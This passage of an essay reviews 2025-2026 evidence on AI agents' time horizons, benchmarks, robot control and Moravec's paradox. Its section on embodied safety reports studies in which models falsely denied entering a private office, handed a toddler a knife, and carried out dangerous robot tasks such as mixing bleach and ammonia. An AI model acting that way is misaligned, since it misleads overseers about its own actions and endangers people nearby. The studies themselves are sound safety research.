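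This is a poor result for the chatbot, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could plan a campaign. For eight weeks, the chatbot was under instructions to mention the policy in passing, at most once per relevant session. A skilled human persuader under the same restriction might have done no better.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied something more like a relationship. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with both a person and a disguised AI agent. The participants trusted the agent more than the person and were more likely to do what it asked, but the sample was very small and the researchers set each day's agenda.

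Under both explanations, a long campaign should be harder for a model than a short argument. None of these experiments tested this properly. A proper test would give a model several months to persuade someone, let it decide when to write, and compare it with experienced people working under the same conditions.

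## Tests of agents that work on computers

Measuring how well agents act is harder than measuring how well models persuade, because agents' tasks range from looking up one fact to weeks of programming. METR, the organisation whose figures Patel cited, puts these tasks on one scale, the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

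### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear standard of success that a program can check. Before testing AI agents on them, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as quickly as they can. Several people usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable timings, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those.

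An agent then attempts each task six times. METR plots its successes against the human times and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time a person needs. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how steeply its odds fall as tasks get longer. At 50% success the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t at which β log₂ t equals α.

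METR gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of about 137 minutes, the task length at which it has an even chance of success. If doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, the odds would be 1 to 2 (a 33% chance) on a 274-minute task and 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a 34-minute task. GPT-5's 80% horizon would therefore be about half an hour.

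The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, because METR gives them roughly the same instructions as the agent. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

### From two hours to a working week

By November 2026, the best published horizon was about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of that length, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than 17 times GPT-5's horizon. METR (2026) had earlier calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since GPT-2. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's two hours to only about ten by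 November 2026.

The comparison is approximate because METR changed the tasks. In May 2026 it warned that its existing task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new set with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

The human timings are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) recalculated the earlier horizons to allow for uncertainty in those timings. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the timings were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version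 of the analysis, so we can be more confident about the speed of progress than about any single horizon.

An agent with a one-week horizon is also less dependable than that figure suggests. With the same simple slope as before, an agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of ten hours and a 99% horizon of about 24 minutes. Someone who has to pay a shop's rent every month needs a success rate much closer to 99% than to 50%.

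### What takes people longer also defeats agents more often

In METR's tests, AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, whereas they would succeed more often if difficulty were reversed between people and machines. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and found that human time predicted this well overall, but tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the systems. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

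Human and machine difficulty agree more closely here than in the comparisons of exam questions. But the tasks are all of a similar kind, and the agreement weakens elsewhere. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, it found little correlation between the time people needed and whether the AI succeeded. One possible reason is that a person needs ten minutes to watch a ten-minute video, however easy the question about it is. These questions are the closest METR's tests have come to perception, the subject of Moravec's original claim, and there too the AI did not tend to do better on the questions that took people longer.

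Roughly the same software tasks are hard for people and for agents. Moravec's paradox could still hold between different kinds of computer work, for instance if agents were much better at programming than at operating a spreadsheet with a mouse.

### Programming and other work that a program can check

Terminal Bench 4.0 tests agents on long jobs that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%, according to the software company MindStudio. Benchmark designers choose tasks that current models find hard, so a score of 58% is not necessarily a sign of weakness in the field where agents are strongest. Comparing an agent with a programmer would require a human score on the same tasks.

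METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on a version of a well-known contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

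Benchmarks cannot show how much agents help in a workplace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work by a small team, which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

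The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued as before. The unreleased models make that less plausible. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

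Even if the estimate is right, it applies to people working with agents. An engineer who gives an agent well-chosen pieces of work and discards the bad results can gain a lot, even if the agent could not run the project itself. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to messier work.

### Operating ordinary software through the screen

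An agent can also use a computer the way an office worker does, by looking at the screen, moving the pointer and typing. This is the kind of computer work closest to perception and movement, because the agent has to find the right button, click on it and notice whether anything happened. Barnett's browsing agent failed at this in early 2025.

In July 2025, METR estimated that models had time horizons of an hour or more on many programming and reasoning benchmarks, but only about two minutes when using a computer through the screen. It suggested that poor tools might be partly responsible for the gap. METR also found that horizons in the different fields it studied were growing at similar rates, though from very different starting points.

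OSWorld is one of the main benchmarks for agents that work on computers. The original version, from 2024, gave agents everyday tasks in real applications, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and used scripts to check the state of the computer afterwards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on its successor, OSWorld 2.0, and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations of its speed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

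People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, but that figure does not show how they would do on version 2.0, so Astra may be better or worse than a typical office worker at these tasks. It still fails more than a quarter of them, and any business that let it work unsupervised would have to find out which tasks it had failed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra were both tested on Terminal Bench and OSWorld 2.0, which allows a rough comparison of progress. From Sol to Astra, the odds of success rose by a factor of about 2.3 on Terminal Bench and about 1.4 on OSWorld 2.0, which tests screen use. Astra was also almost twice as fast at screen use. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a general pattern, and a fair comparison would need tasks that take people the same amount of time.

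Both accounts can explain why screen use came later than programming. On the evolutionary account, the reason could be that screen use requires sight and hand-eye coordination. On the training account, people have published a vast amount of code but few recordings of themselves clicking through menus. The accounts differ more about what should happen next. The training account predicts that screen use will catch up quickly, because scripts can check most of these tasks and developers can reset a virtual computer at any time, which makes practice easy. The rise from horizons of a few minutes to Astra's score fits this prediction.

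### Work that no program can mark

Language models' largest weakness in late 2026 is in work that only a competent person can judge. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

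METR's November update also included open-ended work. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written with Narayanan, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

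In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the difference between benchmarks and daily work using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own employees' tasks. An extrapolation from benchmark scores implied that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the internal figures with benchmark-based estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

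Some of that gap probably comes from the measurements. METR times newcomers, and a job that takes a newcomer a day might take an employee who knows the project only an hour, so the same work would count as a much shorter task inside the company. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks are impossible. If more than one request in five could not succeed, for example because the data did not exist, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length. These objections make the factor of 33 unreliable as a measure of ability, but only very large errors could eliminate the gap.

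METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when automated tests score it. Code can pass its tests and still be badly documented or hard to maintain. Part of the apparent difference between programming and open-ended work therefore comes from how each is graded, and agents' programming would look worse if an experienced engineer had to accept it.

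In October 2025 Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs in fields such as design, architecture and video. Judges compared each agent's work with the original freelancer's. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11 hours, so length was part of the difficulty. But the simple curve for GPT-5 would give it about a 17% chance of success on a software task that long, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the low score. Agents have improved so much since then that the 2.5% figure doesn't show how they would perform in late 2026.

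In early 2025 the company Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time. It starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs and on average finished with more money than the human participant. But every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and the models rarely recovered. Average profit hides these failures, because a model that makes large profits in four runs and goes bankrupt in the fifth can still have a good average.

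### Slips, memory and tools

An agent may fail at a long task for reasons unrelated to evolution or to the effort that judging requires. The simplest is that small random errors accumulate over many steps, as they did for Moravec's Cart.

METR's results suggest that such slips are only part of the explanation. On tasks near its horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on about another third. If it had an even chance on each attempt, all six attempts at a task would have the same outcome only about once in 32 tasks. Across all the systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

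Most failures therefore depend more on the task than on luck. An agent that fails a task tends to fail it again, which suggests that it lacks a skill or piece of knowledge the task requires. Errors can still accumulate within such a task if it offers many chances to make mistakes that the agent does not notice. But letting the agent try again will help less than it would if failures came from random slips.

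Memory is another possible explanation. A language model starts each call with only the text that the surrounding software gives it. This software, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), assembles the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the state of the work. If the harness drops the note about Thursday's delivery, the model has no way to remember the delivery. In Vending-Bench, however, Andon Labs found no clear relation between when runs collapsed and when the model's memory became full. Fraser's short password puzzles had already provided some evidence against the memory explanation.

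Poor tools may have been more important, especially for screen use. When a harness gives the model a blurred screenshot or misplaces its clicks, the agent can fail at a task the model might understand. The connection between knowing and acting, which Patel and Erdil disagreed about, would then depend partly on ordinary engineering. This would also explain why some agents improved sharply at a task without a corresponding improvement in how well they could talk about it.

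### Do agents lack a model of the world?

Some sceptics think better tools will not be enough, because agents lack an internal picture of the world they act in. *Agentic AI gets lost* makes this case with Zork, a text adventure from the late 1970s in which the player explores underground rooms and collects treasure. Human players gradually build a map and a sense of what each object is for. ChatGPT's agent mode made valid moves but had no discernible goal, and its best score in ten games was 40 out of 350.

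An earlier experiment by the researcher Berry Gerrits had similar results with ordinary chatbots. None scored more than 75 points, and they often repeated actions that had already failed. One reader of the essay noted that the internet is full of guides to Zork, so the agent either could not retrieve what it had learned from them or could not turn it into moves. Erdil had made the same observation about Claude and Pokémon.

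The sceptic calls this a small test and expects agents to get better at such games, but it remains open whether they will do so by building an efficient model of the game or by brute force. More recent results on ARC-AGI-3 bear on both the improvement and the method. This benchmark is a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which a player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

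To need fewer moves than a person in an unfamiliar game, an agent must infer how the game works from a few observations rather than try things at random. This ability is much of what people mean by a model of the world. The result also comes close to the achievement that Besiroglu said would change his mind, completing a game too new for the training data to contain a tutorial.

MindStudio points out that Astra played with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, while OpenAI's chart compares it with older models that played under less favourable conditions. That weakens the comparison with older models more than the comparison with people, who also remember their reasoning between steps. The ARC Prize team cautions that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. The games are small, and the player can see most of what matters, whereas a shopkeeper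 has to allow for problems that are out of sight, such as a delay the supplier hasn't reported. Finding efficient moves can also take an enormous amount of computing, so the sceptic may still be right to suspect brute force there.

### Which explanation fits the failures

On the evolutionary account, agents lack the ability to hold a goal, notice failure and recover from it. Week-long programming tasks require all of these abilities. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An agent that completes half of such tasks has to keep its goal through many failures and change its method, much as Cousteau's octopus did. Exploring an unfamiliar game requires the same abilities, and Astra does it about as well as people do.

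A defender of the Moravec explanation could reply that software and small games are unusually orderly settings, and that recovering from failure is harder when other people are involved or the agent cannot see what went wrong. This is plausible, but it attributes the difficulty to unclear feedback, as the training account does, rather than to how long ago the abilities evolved.

The open-ended tasks are even harder to explain on the evolutionary account. Designing evaluations of AI systems and scoring philosophical arguments are recent activities in evolutionary terms, so if we date the tasks by the activity itself, models should have mastered them early. If we date them by older abilities, such as judging whom to trust, it is hard to see why philosophy should depend on those abilities more than persuasion does. The training account explains the difficulty more easily, because competent judges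 disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it takes months to learn whether a new evaluation was useful.

The same two tasks are also a problem for the claim that models talk well and act badly. Both mainly require writing text, either a design for a test or a score for an argument. Models do badly at them, yet complete week-long programming jobs that involve thousands of actions. By late 2026, whether a program can check the result seems to predict a model's success better than whether the task is verbal or agentic.

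## Experiments with language models controlling robots

In 2026 several groups of researchers connected language models to robots and let the models choose the movements for tasks like seeing a cup and picking it up, which Moravec's one-year-old could do. Both accounts predict that grasping will come late, and therefore that the models will do badly.

### Ways to connect a language model to a robot

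In direct control, the language model outputs the numbers that set the robot's movements. These can be the force at each joint, the joint angles, or the gripper's next position and tilt. If the model outputs a gripper position, ordinary geometry software calculates how the joints must turn. The model then receives new camera images and outputs the next movement.

A language model can also write a program that controls the robot. The program runs at whatever speed the robot needs, and the model rewrites it after seeing how it performed.

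Alternatively, the language model can leave the movements to a pretrained policy, a separate network that has already learned them. A walking policy accepts commands such as "forward" or "turn left" and keeps the robot on its feet. For arms, the usual choice is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which developers train on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The language model then gives the VLA instructions and can overrule it.

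The choice matters partly because language models are slow. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments at Anthropic, reports that a controller has to adjust a legged robot's joints about 83 times a second to keep it upright. Language models that answered without extended reasoning made only 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The Stanford Cart was also slow, because it stopped to compute before each metre of travel. An arm fixed to a table doesn't fall over between commands, so its controller can be slower.

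Writing a program avoids much of this problem and uses a strength of language models. In August 2025, Anthropic asked employees who were not roboticists to carry out tasks with a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at everything the participants had completed. Connecting to the robot had also delayed one of the human teams, so some of this speed advantage reflects software skills rather than control of movement.

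### Direct control in mid-2026

Berman and colleagues' main test of direct control used a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Each model made 200 attempts. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in only 11 (5.5%), and the worst in none. Newer models generally got further before failing. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was much more likely than its predecessors to reach, touch and grasp the right object.

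Legged robots were harder to control. No model ever got a simulated humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. Slow responses cannot explain this, because the researchers paused the simulation while each model chose its next action. Some models wrote programs that balanced a simulated robot dog for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable balance.

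The arm did much better when a language model supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA) called MolmoAct, but every combination was still worse than MolmoAct alone. The language models overruled good suggestions from MolmoAct. Mythos Preview overruled it too often and finished behind two older Claude models that deferred more. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, overruling it was useful, and Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a substantial share of them.

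Some failures under direct control came from misjudging where objects were. The researchers gave the models a cursor, a small red cross that they could move around the gripper camera's image to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Adding a depth map, which shows distances across the whole scene, made little difference. The cursor did not improve the arm or the model's knowledge of how to move it, so much of the original failure must have come from difficulty getting a usable distance from an image.

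Opus 4.6 had similar trouble steering a real robot dog with a crosshair drawn on the camera image. When a small rubbish bin appeared ahead, the model noted that the bin was to the left of the crosshair and concluded that it was out of the way. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. The model had explained its decision clearly but was wrong about whether the bin was in the robot's path.

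### A general model overtakes the specialists

Two months later, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, had come first on RoboDojo, a public benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra received three camera views and the current positions of the arms. On each turn it set a new target for one or both grippers, with a limit of 100 turns per attempt. It had no training or examples specific to the tasks.

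In 2,100 attempts, Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time and ranked above all 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. The best of these, DM0.5, succeeded 19.34% of the time. Two other language models did far worse with the same controls. GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88% of the time and DeepSeek-Flash 1.92%, though DeepSeek-Flash made only 420 attempts.

Astra's average conceals very uneven results. RoboDojo sorts its tasks into five groups and averages the groups' success rates:

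| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best robot policy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% | 17.00% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 20.42% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.25% | 19.50% | 32.25% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 4.42% |

Astra's overall lead depends on the last group. DM0.5 averages 23.7% on the other four, compared with Astra's 20.4%. A benchmark with more tasks involving plugs and test tubes and fewer involving unusual instructions would have ranked the specialist first.

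Zhang and colleagues also gave the language models a written description of each task and the stages at which the benchmark awards partial credit, both taken from the benchmark's documentation. The robot policies did not have this text, and the researchers did not rerun them with it. The text didn't describe any movements, so it probably helped most when the hard part was understanding what to do. It could account for some of Astra's overall lead, which was only about three percentage points. It probably doesn't account for the gap of 31% to 4% on open-ended instructions, and it cannot explain why GPT-5.5, which received the same text, did so badly.

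The contrast is sharper in individual tasks. Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts at "solve equation", in which every robot policy scored zero. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59.3% of the time. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's play, but it failed all 50 attempts, while the best robot policy succeeded in 90%. Astra also failed every attempt at tic-tac-toe, a game that Narayanan lists among the things easy for both people and machines. The robot version requires both choosing moves and handling pieces, two abilities that Moravec had compared in chess.

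The distinction between understanding and touch does not explain every result. Pushing a T-shaped block into place depends on contact between the gripper and the block, yet Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts and no robot policy exceeded 0.7%. Astra also folded clothes better than any of the four strongest robot policies. In both tasks the robot can probably stop after each movement, look at the result and correct it. Astra's results with moving targets were mixed. It scored 4 out of 100 on one task of picking objects from a conveyor belt and 62 on another.

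On 34 of the tasks, Astra was shown one successful attempt with the same objects arranged differently. This should have helped if Astra's main problem was knowing what to do rather than moving precisely. Instead, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a description in words. Astra may have copied positions that were right only for the other arrangement, or the longer prompt may have distracted it.

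Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots early because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe or physically unreasonable movements, some of which damaged equipment. One of the 33 attempts they kept succeeded completely. Those attempts are not a fair sample, so they don't give a reliable success rate, but evidently a model can lead a simulated benchmark and still be unfit to run a real arm without safeguards.

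### What goes wrong at the gripper

Because success rates do not show which movement caused a failure, *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined Astra's individual actions on 12 benchmarks, including RoboDojo. Astra had to state what each action was meant to achieve, such as lifting a bowl. A second instance of the model then used images from before and after the action to check whether it had achieved that aim, and gave a reason for each failure.

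Only 0.2% of the failed actions contradicted the aim Astra had stated, for instance by going to a different object. Astra almost always aimed for the target it had stated, so its failures usually had another cause. The figure excludes cases where Astra stated the wrong target and then acted on it, as it would if the task called for key 3 but Astra said it would press key 7 and did so.

More than half of the failed actions were failures to grasp an object or keep hold of it. About three in five of these happened as the gripper closed. Typically it pinched only a rim or an edge, or closed just beside or above the object. Astra had found the right object and moved the gripper to it, but the gripper was slightly off in depth or to one side. The red cross had helped Mythos Preview with much the same problem.

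Astra was better at recovering. It recovered from 57.7% of its failed actions within the same attempt, for example by grasping again and lifting the object. About half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action. In one case it could not grasp a ball inside a cup, so it picked up the cup with the ball in it.

Astra recovered from 63.7% of failures to grasp or hold an object, but from only 35.7% of alignment failures, in which a held object misses its target, such as when a plug ends up beside the socket. Giving Astra more actions did not close this gap. In 9.5% of the grasp failures, Astra did not notice that the gripper was empty and continued the lifting or carrying motion.

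These figures depend on a critic that was the same model it judged. It agreed with human annotators on 79% of outcomes and 81% of the reasons for failure, and on more than 90% of both after the annotators reconsidered the disagreements. About four-fifths of the failed actions came from RoboDojo, so the overall percentages mostly describe that benchmark. Du and colleagues counted a failure as recovered even if the whole attempt later failed.

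### Practice and two hands

By late November, models were controlling a simulated humanoid with some success. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten household and industrial tasks for a robot with three-fingered hands. Each model practised each task five times, kept any notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task ten times in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

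Every model walked the robot to its destination every time, whereas in July no model could get the same type of humanoid to stand up. The results are comparable only if the models had to balance the robot themselves. If a ready-made walking controller balanced it, the later result shows that models can steer a humanoid, which is much easier than keeping it upright.

With the hands, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part fully onto a cart brought by a conveyor belt. But across the models' 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes in total ended up in the rack, and every attempt at loading a washing machine ended with it empty. The reader who defended Moravec's paradox against Narayanan had given filling a dishwasher as the example of a hard task.

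Fitting the part onto the cart seems to require precision, so the models could apparently do some kinds of precise work. Unlike the models in Zhang and colleagues' main test, these could practise each task and save code that worked. In a similar experiment, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write a program for two simulated hands to play a full-size piano and revise it through trial and error. After 33 attempts, its version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" scored 0.902 on a measure of correct notes, slightly above the 0.886 of a network trained for the piece by reinforcement learning. A harder excerpt from a Chopin nocturne reached only 0.599 after 150 attempts. When a program controls the hands, the timing doesn't depend on how fast the model responds, and the simulation provides exact feedback on which keys sounded. Handling a wet plate or a crumpled shirt provides much less exact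 feedback.

### The same situation in words and in action

None of these robot tests compares talking and acting on the same problem. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (December 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then as tasks for a simulated robot that the model controlled. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse.

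Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates are not estimates of how often real robots would do such things.

The two examples probably have different causes. A model could bring the knife because it misunderstood what it saw or who was asking, which is a failure of perception or judgment. The false denial was verbal and required no physical skill, and Fable had enough information to suspect the truth. A model can therefore describe a hypothetical robot honestly and still be dishonest about what its own robot has just done, and clumsiness does not explain the difference.

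Two earlier studies varied the interface while keeping the tasks the same. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, October 2026) gave seven models five dangerous jobs, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for instructions in text, 25% when they had to write code for a robot, and 19% when they directed its grippers from camera images.

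The models refused far less often when they had to act than when they only had to write a plan. Models that were told they controlled a robot but only had to write a plan refused 84% of the time, so being told this made little difference. When the models had to act, they refused only 18% of the time even after the researchers told them what everything on the table was, so failure to recognise the objects does not fully explain the drop. Six of the models then controlled real robot arms through gripper positions, and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

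None of the 174 real runs in which a model went along with the burner task included any mention of pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models name these dangers when asked about them in text. Their knowledge of the dangers did not affect what they did, much as Claude stayed stuck in Mount Moon even though it could have advised a player there. Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each task, and another AI model labelled the simulated runs, so the exact percentages could change with a larger study.

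The November study *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) used instructions that sounded harmless but that the scene made dangerous. In one task, a robot has to move a knife off a cutting board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt presented eleven such tasks in six ways, ranging from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm. In the knife task, models chose the toy box in 4 of 240 single answers, but in 69 of 120 episodes when they acted step by step.

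The unsafe episodes had little to do with physical skill, because the robot came with ready-made commands for picking up, placing and pouring. In 73% of them, the model correctly pointed out the hazard before it acted but didn't change its next command in response.

Three models whose weights anyone can download accounted for all of the overall rise in unsafe actions in Alt's study. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% unsafe actions in chat to 80% with the arm. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 showed no measurable rise as a group, so a gap between talking and acting is not inevitable in language models. But Sun and colleagues found that every model they tested, including Astra, refused less when it controlled a robot. The two studies used different tasks and controls, and it remains unclear whether the best models have closed the gap in general or only for tasks like Alt's.

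These three studies measure whether a model behaves safely, not whether it can do the job. A robot that puts the can on the burner has carried out its instruction competently. The training account explains the difference between text and action simply. Developers do almost all of their safety training in chat and in software, where examples are plentiful and easy to judge. Under the evolutionary account, the models fail because they lack an evolutionarily old sense of danger. That could be true of the models that failed, but it does not explain why they refuse when the same danger is described in text.

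### What the two accounts can say

Astra's first place on RoboDojo is hard to reconcile with the training account. On that account, a model that learned mainly from text and pictures should have lost to networks trained on robot data. A defender can point out that 22% is still a poor score and that the specialist networks had little data. The defender could also separate each task into knowing what to do, which text and pictures teach, and making contact accurately, which they hardly teach. The table supports this division, since Astra led on open-ended instructions and the specialists led on precision. But this version of the account came after the result, and nobody seems to have used it to predict that a language model would come first.

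The large improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra does not settle the matter either. Evolutionary age cannot explain it, just as it cannot explain the models' progress in arithmetic, but the training account explains it only if we know what changed in training. OpenAI might have added practice at controlling robots, or better image understanding might have been enough. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that Astra's training data included material related to the benchmark.

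The evolutionary account fits Astra's results well. Solving equations is a recent skill, and Astra could often do it, but it failed every time at fitting a tube into a rack, which relies on ancient skills of sight and touch. DM0.5 had the opposite results, inserting the tubes in most attempts but never solving an equation. Since the skills are the same age in both cases, age alone cannot determine which task is harder for a machine, and what the machine learned from matters at least as much.

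A supporter could answer that Moravec was comparing how hard each ability is to build, not the strengths of two particular machines. Computers could do arithmetic from the start, whereas after decades of robotics research DM0.5 still fails to insert the tubes in about four in ten attempts. This is a good reply, and it fits the poor scores of every robot policy on precision tasks. It also limits the paradox to Moravec's original claim, which was about seeing and moving.

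The experiments give less support to extending Moravec's claim to agents in general. Astra often kept its goal, noticed a failure and tried something else, which are the evolutionarily old abilities that agents lack according to the extended claim. It recovered from most of its failed actions, and when it didn't, the cause was usually a small position error or the physical effect of contact. If it lacked persistence or flexibility, we would expect it to give up after a missed grasp or repeat the same movement. That lack also wouldn't explain why it was worse at recovering from a misaligned plug than from a dropped bowl.

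If the training account is right, precision should rise quickly in tasks that a simulator can reproduce faithfully and score after each attempt, as may already have happened with the conveyor part and the simple piano piece. It should rise more slowly in laundry and dishwashing, which, like hammering, are hard to simulate faithfully. The evolutionary account gives no reason to expect robots to fit a part onto a cart before they can put a shirt into a machine, since both tasks depend on the same long-evolved hand-eye coordination.

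## Predictions compared with the order in which abilities arrived

Supporters of both accounts have mostly explained results after seeing them. Dated forecasts are a stricter test, because the forecasters had to commit to an order before anyone knew it. Several people made such forecasts, and some of their dates have now passed.

### Moravec's dates and Moravec's order

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations a second. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about a rare interview with him, he spent months in libraries estimating how much calculation a dollar had bought over the previous century, from clerks with pen and paper to mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and silicon chips. He extended that trend to forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the brain's speed before 2010 and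 a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

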